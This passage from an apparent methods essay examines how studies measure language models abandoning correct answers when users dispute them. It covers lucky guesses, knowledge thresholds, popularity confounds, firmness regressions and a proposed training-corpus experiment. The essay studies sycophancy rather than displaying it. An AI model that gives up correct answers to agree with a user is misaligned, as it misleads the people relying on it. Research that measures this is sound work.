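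The rates for right and wrong answers also show how much of Llama's popularity gap could come from wrong answers. With the single message, Llama switched on 82.0% of the questions about the least popular third of subjects and 52.7% of those about the most popular third, a gap of 29 points. The paper doesn't give accuracy for each third. Suppose it was 20%, 45% and 82%, which averages to Llama's actual 49%. If popularity had no effect of its own, the switch rates would be:

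- least popular third: 0.20 × 56.6% + 0.80 × 83.0% = 77.7%
- most popular third: 0.82 × 56.6% + 0.18 × 83.0% = 61.4%

The mix of right and wrong answers alone would thus produce about 16 of the 29 points. This estimate depends on the assumed accuracies. If they were closer together, at 30%, 48% and 69%, the mix would produce 10 points. No set of accuracies could produce more than 26, the difference between Llama's two rates.

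Sixteen points is probably too high even if the assumed accuracies are correct. Llama's wrong answers mostly concern obscure subjects, so the 83.0% already includes any effect of popularity. To separate popularity from correctness, suppose the gap between how often Llama gives up wrong answers and right ones is the same in each popularity third. The published rates are then consistent only if that gap is about 19 points. The mix of right and wrong answers would explain about 12 of the 29 points, and Llama would give up 67% of its right answers in the least popular third and 49% in the most popular. Llama therefore still seems to give up right answers less often on popular subjects, though lucky guesses could account for part of the difference.

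The other four models gave up right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate in this condition, so the mix of right and wrong answers can explain at most 5 points of any gap between their thirds. The mix could matter more in the main test, where their gaps were larger, but checking this would require a breakdown by correctness.

### How lucky guesses create a popularity gap

Leaving out wrong first answers doesn't solve the problem. Consider an invented test with two options per question, in which frequency has no effect on how well a model keeps what it knows. The model knows the answers to 900 of 1,000 questions about famous subjects and 200 of 1,000 about obscure ones. It guesses on the rest and gets half of them right. When the user objects, it gives up 20% of the facts it knows and 60% of its correct guesses.

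| | Famous | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |
| Lucky guesses | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Flips of known facts (20%) | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Flips of lucky guesses (60%) | 30 | 240 | 270 |
| All flips | 210 | 280 | 490 |
| Flip rate among right answers | 22% | 47% | 32% |

The flip rate is more than twice as high for obscure subjects as for famous ones, although the model gives up facts it knows at the same rate for both. The gap arises because lucky guesses make up two thirds of the right answers about obscure subjects and only 5% of those about famous ones. In 220 of the 490 flips, the model gave up a fact it knew.

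Stratifying by popularity, or adding popularity to a regression, doesn't change this, because the 490 flips split into groups of 210 and 280 that each still mix known facts with guesses. Any weighted average of the two groups' flip rates is between 22% and 47%, which is above the 20% rate at which the model gives up known facts.

Popularity could help to separate them, but only with a strong assumption. A two-option test reveals how many answers were guesses, because the wrong ones are half of them. A researcher would therefore know that the right answers consist of 900 known facts and 50 lucky guesses in one group, and 200 and 400 in the other. If f is the flip rate for known facts and g the rate for lucky guesses, then

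900f + 50g = 210

200f + 400g = 280

These equations give the correct values, f = 20% and g = 60%. But they use the same f for both groups, so the adjustment can estimate overridden knowledge only by assuming that frequency doesn't affect how well a model holds on to a known fact. It therefore can't test whether a model holds on to frequent facts better than rare ones.

A researcher could avoid that assumption by putting the same pressure on the model's wrong first answers. If the model knows nothing about a question, its wrong guesses should change about as often as its lucky ones. If 60% of the wrong answers changed, the researcher would subtract 0.6 × 450 = 270 flips from the 490. This only works if the model has no partial knowledge, since even a vague memory would make it keep right answers more often than wrong ones.

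### Stricter tests of knowing

A more direct solution is to ask each question several times before applying any pressure. In the two-option example, a random guesser gives five right answers in a row only once in 32 attempts. If the model always answers correctly when it knows the fact, requiring five correct answers out of five removes nearly all the guesses. The result is much worse if the model repeats its guesses:

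| Test of knowing | Flip rate, famous | Flip rate, obscure | Flips that overrode knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 22% | 47% | 220 of 490 |
| Five out of five, guesses vary at random | 20% | 24% | 220 of 237 |
| Five out of five, half the guesses never vary | 21% | 41% | 220 of 363 |
| Five out of five, no guess ever varies | 22% | 47% | 220 of 490 |

Models can repeat an answer consistently without knowing that it is right. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined wrong answers that a model gave in all 15 random samples and in its single most likely reply. It tested nine Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied between samples, but the number they repeated every time stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repetition is therefore not a more reliable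 sign of knowledge in larger models.

A test that requires the right answer excludes repeated mistakes, but whatever makes a model repeat a wrong guess can also make it repeat a lucky one. A model that answers "France" for every person named Pierre will be right each time if the question is about a French Pierre. *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate category, "Confident Unknown", for wrong answers that a model repeats consistently. There is no matching category for lucky answers, because consistency alone can't distinguish them from knowledge.

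Varying the question catches some of these cases. With lettered options, a model may prefer one letter. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, swapped the letters of the right answer and one wrong answer while leaving the text in place. A model must change its letter to stay correct, so one that always chooses B will fail. Swapping letters doesn't catch shortcuts based on the content. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) addresses these by counting a prediction as exact recall only if the model is confident and isn't relying on a shortcut. The reverse questions that Calderon and colleagues used would also help, because a model that guesses France from the name Pierre can't use the same shortcut to name Pierre when asked about France.

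Lucky guesses are rarer on open questions about names, which is another reason to test directors instead of countries or genres. If a model guessed among 20 plausible directors for each obscure film, only 40 of its 800 guesses would be right, compared with 400 in the two-option test. The flip rate for obscure films would then be 27%, even if one correct answer counted as knowing the director.

A strict test also removes known facts that the model recalls unreliably, and these may be the ones it is most likely to give up under pressure. If the test requires five correct answers out of five, a fact that the model recalls in 98% of attempts passes 90% of the time, while a fact it recalls in 80% of attempts passes only 33% of the time. If the model recalls rare facts less reliably on average, the test keeps most of the frequent facts but only the best-remembered rare ones, which could make frequency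 seem to matter less than it does.

A lenient test of what a model knows can exaggerate the popularity gap by admitting guesses, while a strict test can hide the gap by discarding weak knowledge. De Marez and colleagues kept items with at least one correct answer in 20 attempts, and only 7% of those items had exactly one. Requiring at least 10 correct answers would have removed about a quarter of the items, and requiring all 20 would have removed 58%.

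Reporting results at several thresholds avoids having to choose one. *When to Trust Context* (2025) samples 32 answers to each question and sorts the questions into four levels, from "Unknown" (no correct answers) to "Highly Known" (at least 85% correct). If the popularity gap shrinks steadily as the threshold rises, guesses or unreliable recall were producing it. A gap that stays the same among highly known facts is much better evidence that frequency itself makes models less likely to give up those facts under pressure.

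### When popularity is a confounder

A confounder influences both a supposed cause and its effect, so it can make the two seem connected when they aren't. In most of these experiments, the supposed cause is pressure. If every question receives the same pressure, a subject's popularity can't influence which questions receive it, so popularity doesn't confound the effect of pressure. Comparing each question's answers with and without pressure therefore requires no adjustment for popularity.

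Adjusting for popularity matters when some questions get more pressure than others. In ordinary conversations, users may dispute answers about obscure subjects more often, either because they trust those answers less or because more of those answers are wrong. A comparison of disputed and undisputed answers in chat logs would then partly compare obscure subjects with famous ones. The same problem can arise if a researcher tests a mild objection on one set of questions and a strong objection on another.

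Even where popularity isn't a confounder, it changes averages. In the main test, Llama switched on 84.6%, 78.7% and 53.8% of questions from the least popular to the most popular third. A question set with 80% of its subjects from the least popular third, 15% from the middle and 5% from the most popular would give an average of 82%. With 10%, 20% and 70%, the average would be 62%, although the model behaves identically in both sets. Either number can be correct for the questions it describes. Huang and Zhang write such an average as

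total effect = Σ (share of items in group) × (average effect in group)

Items are grouped by how close the model is to changing its answer, but the formula works equally well if they are grouped by popularity. A reader can use the rate for each group to calculate the average for any other mix of questions, which isn't possible with only a single total.

Seo and colleagues found that wrong claims from a user overturned 24% to 26% of right answers about people, the arts and sports, but only 13% to 15% of those about history and geography. The questions about people, the arts and sports were also harder, but the differences remained when the team compared topics within each level of difficulty. The team concluded that models hold knowledge about specific people, works and events less firmly. That is plausible, but matching questions by difficulty doesn't fully match them by how often models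 know the answer. Two questions can be equally hard even if one has many more plausible answers, which affects how many of the right answers are lucky guesses.

### Comparing models that know different facts

Popularity can distort comparisons between models. Suppose, unlike in the earlier example, that higher frequency makes models less likely to give up a fact. Two models each give up 10% of the famous facts they know and 40% of the obscure ones. Both know 900 famous facts, but model A knows 200 obscure facts and model B knows 700.

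| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Famous facts given up | 90 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Obscure facts given up | 80 of 200 | 280 of 700 |
| All known facts given up | 15% | 23% |
| Average with equal weight for famous and obscure facts | 25% | 25% |

Model B seems more sycophantic only because its knowledge includes more obscure facts. Improving a model's knowledge of rare subjects could raise its measured flip rate without making it more likely to give up any given fact under pressure.

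Leaving unknown facts in the test distorts the comparison in the other direction, in favor of the model that has learned more facts. In the experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues, larger models gave the remembered answer more often when a prompt contradicted it. The rank correlation between model size and how often models gave the remembered answer was about 0.8 for questions about book authors, company founders and athletes' sports, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages. All but the smallest models had already learned most capitals and languages, whereas several of the smaller ones had learned none of the book authors and so had no remembered answer to give. Much of the apparent benefit of size for authors, founders and sports may therefore come from greater knowledge rather than greater resistance to contradiction.

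One of the two main ways to correct for popularity is to compare models only on facts that both know, as De Marez and colleagues did with base and tuned models. This restriction can change the result noticeably. Gupta and colleagues found that a small Qwen model gave way more often when they moved a formatting instruction from the user's objection into the question. The increase was 14.3 points on the 42 items that the model knew, but 19.0 points on the 36 of those that a second model also knew.

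Comparing models only on shared items makes it harder to study the effect of frequency. A fact that many models know is probably famous, so each additional model removes more of the obscure facts. Ten models might share hardly any long-tail facts, and comparing them would then provide little evidence about such facts.

The other correction is to give the popularity groups the same weights for every model, as in the last row of the table. This keeps obscure facts that only some models know. It works only if each model knows enough facts in every group. It also assumes that the obscure facts one model knows are as hard to maintain under pressure as those another model knows, which may be false because a weaker model probably knows only the easiest of them. Reporting both versions would show whether the choice affects the models' ranking.

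### Controlling for firmness

Frequency may protect a fact by increasing firmness, which would make firmness a mediator (a variable that carries an effect) rather than a confounder. Controlling for firmness removes the part of the effect that runs through it and leaves the direct effect, here any influence of frequency on the push itself.

Two regressions on known items separate these effects. In both, p is the probability of a flip:

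without firmness: ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b log₁₀(documents)

with firmness: ln[p / (1 − p)] = a′ + b′ log₁₀(documents) + c × firmness

The coefficient b is the total change in the log-odds of a flip when the number of documents rises tenfold, including any change that comes through firmness. The coefficient b′ is the change for the same tenfold rise among facts that the model holds equally firmly, and c is the change for each unit of firmness.

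Suppose firmness averages 2 for facts in 10 documents and 4 for facts in 1,000, the average push is 3, and the log-odds of a flip equal the average push minus the firmness. Facts of average firmness then flip 73% of the time at 10 documents and 27% at 1,000. But facts with a firmness of 3 flip half the time, however many documents mention them. The regression with firmness would give c = −1 and b′ = 0. A researcher who ran only that regression might conclude that frequency doesn't matter, even though higher frequency had lowered the flip rate from 73% to 27%.

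Subtracting b′ from b is an unreliable measure of how much of the effect of document count runs through firmness, because adding a useful predictor to a logistic regression usually moves the other coefficients further from zero, even if it is unrelated to the other predictors. If firmness has a standard deviation of 2 among facts with the same number of documents, b in this example will be about −0.65 instead of −1, although each tenfold increase in documents still adds one unit of firmness. It is safer to use the regression with firmness to predict flip rates at different document counts and compare those.

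A nonzero b′ can also arise without a direct effect. An estimate of firmness from only a few sampled answers will be noisy, and the document count will partly stand in for the firmness that the estimate missed, which would make b′ negative.

Believable wrong names can cause the opposite error. A believable name lowers the firmness of the right answer against it, and may also make the model more likely to flip once the user suggests it. When a frequent fact and a rare one have the same firmness, the frequent fact was often tested against a more believable name. It could therefore flip more often, which would make b′ positive even if frequency had no direct effect. Suggesting the same wrong name for frequent and rare facts reduces this problem.

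Some evidence suggests that a direct effect of pretraining frequency would be small. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lineages (training paths from a base model to a released one) from 10 families of open models through 741 checkpoints. They presented a verdict, mostly on a short moral story, as the model's own, had a user dispute it, and recorded which stories each checkpoint yielded on most. In most lineages, the base model's pattern added little to predictions of the released model's pattern beyond what the answers without pressure already predicted. The pattern formed mainly in later training. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, predicting from the checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%.

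If the same holds for facts about entities, later training largely determines which questions are sensitive to pressure at a given starting preference, and document counts would have little direct influence on how much pressure shifts the answer. Document counts could still have an indirect influence through how firmly the model holds its starting answer, because Huang and Cai deliberately set aside whatever the unpressured answers could predict. The result is only suggestive, since moral verdicts have no document frequency comparable to that of a film's director.

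### A direct test

No published study appears to have counted how often facts occur in a model's training corpus, checked that the model knows them, and then had a user dispute them. Gottesman and colleagues came closest, using small models they trained on labeled Wikipedia text. They put altered facts into the prompt and found that the models adopted them less often when the two entities in the fact appeared together more often in the training data. The models also adopted an altered fact more easily when their own answer had kept changing during training, which fits the idea that weakly held facts are overridden first.

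These were base models with at most 1 billion parameters, and the altered facts came as text in the prompt, not as objections from a user. The models answered only 7% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 66% of questions about entities that often appear together. Models this small recall too few rare facts to be suitable for testing whether pressure overrides rare knowledge.

A better candidate is a chat model with an open corpus, such as OLMo 3 7B. Huang and Cai describe two versions of it, Instruct and Think, trained from the same base model, so every fact has the same pretraining count in both. Later training made Instruct somewhat less likely than the base model to abandon a disputed verdict, and Think somewhat more likely. If both versions give up frequent facts less often than rare ones under pressure, the difference probably comes from pretraining. If only one version does,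 later training must at least determine whether the difference appears.

The counts need several checks. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses public indexes of the OLMo 2 and Pythia pretraining corpora that return the number of exact matches for a phrase. These counts are minimums because the search misses copies with a different quotation mark or line break. The OLMo 2 index also omits the separate set of documents used in the final training stage. A failed search and an absent phrase both return nothing, so researchers need to check a count of zero by searching for a phrase that certainly occurs. For films and directors, they would count passages that contain both names and read a sample to see how many state who directed the film.

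Asking only one type of question, such as who directed a film, would keep the number of plausible answers similar. The researchers would sample films evenly across document counts, from fewer than 10 to more than 10,000. They would ask about each film 20 times in several wordings and record the share of correct answers instead of only a pass or fail. They would also measure firmness from the probability of the director's whole name, not just its first word.

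The researchers should use the same wrong names for famous and obscure films, rotating several so that the result doesn't depend only on David Nutter. Each name should belong to a director who was working when the film came out, so that the model can't reject the name from the dates alone.

The two kinds of pressure suggested earlier, a claim in the prompt and a challenge after the reply that names nobody, need separate tests because frequency could protect a fact against one and not the other. In the small chat models that Chen and colleagues examined, one set of attention heads carried the user's opinion whenever the user indicated a preferred answer, but a different set responded to "Are you sure?".

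Each conversation needs a control without pressure. Researchers can delete the user's objection, as Huang and Zhang did, or replace it with a neutral remark, as Huang and Cai did. Even after the neutral remark, the average probability that OLMo 3 7B abandoned the planted verdict was 46% at the end of its first pretraining stage. If a model changes its answers about obscure films more often than about popular ones even without an objection, subtracting the control keeps that instability from being mistaken for deference. The test also needs a control that mentions the wrong name without endorsing it, like the one Yao and colleagues used.

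The researchers should also sample the reply to the objection several times. A model that abandons its answer in 20% of attempts will usually keep it in its most likely reply, so a test with one reply per question may record no flips. Gupta and colleagues took 20 samples per question for this reason.

The main difficulty is finding enough rare facts that the model knows. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flip rates of 20% and 30%, a study needs about 290 known facts in each group. If the model knows 90% of the famous facts, the study needs about 320 questions to find that many. For obscure facts, it needs about 1,450 questions if the model knows 20% of them, and about 5,800 if the model knows 5%. PopQA's questions are spread across 16 types, so researchers would probably have to write many more about directors.

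With these data, the two regressions could separate the explanations. If b is close to zero among highly known facts but clearly negative under a lenient test of knowing, guesses or unreliable recall produced the popularity gap. If b is clearly negative and b′ is close to zero, the model gives up frequent facts less often because it holds them more firmly. If b′ remains negative even when firmness is measured precisely, that would suggest that the same objection also puts less pressure on the model when the fact is frequent.

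Even this test would only observe frequency, not vary it, and famous films differ from obscure ones in many other ways. To test whether frequency is the cause, researchers could add invented films to the training text of an open base model, naming some directors in 10 documents and others in 100, 1,000 or 10,000. They would then tune the model into an assistant and have a user dispute who directed each film. The added text should contain a few errors, because Kim and colleagues found that models favored frequent facts over a contradicting document only when the training corpus wasn't perfectly reliable.
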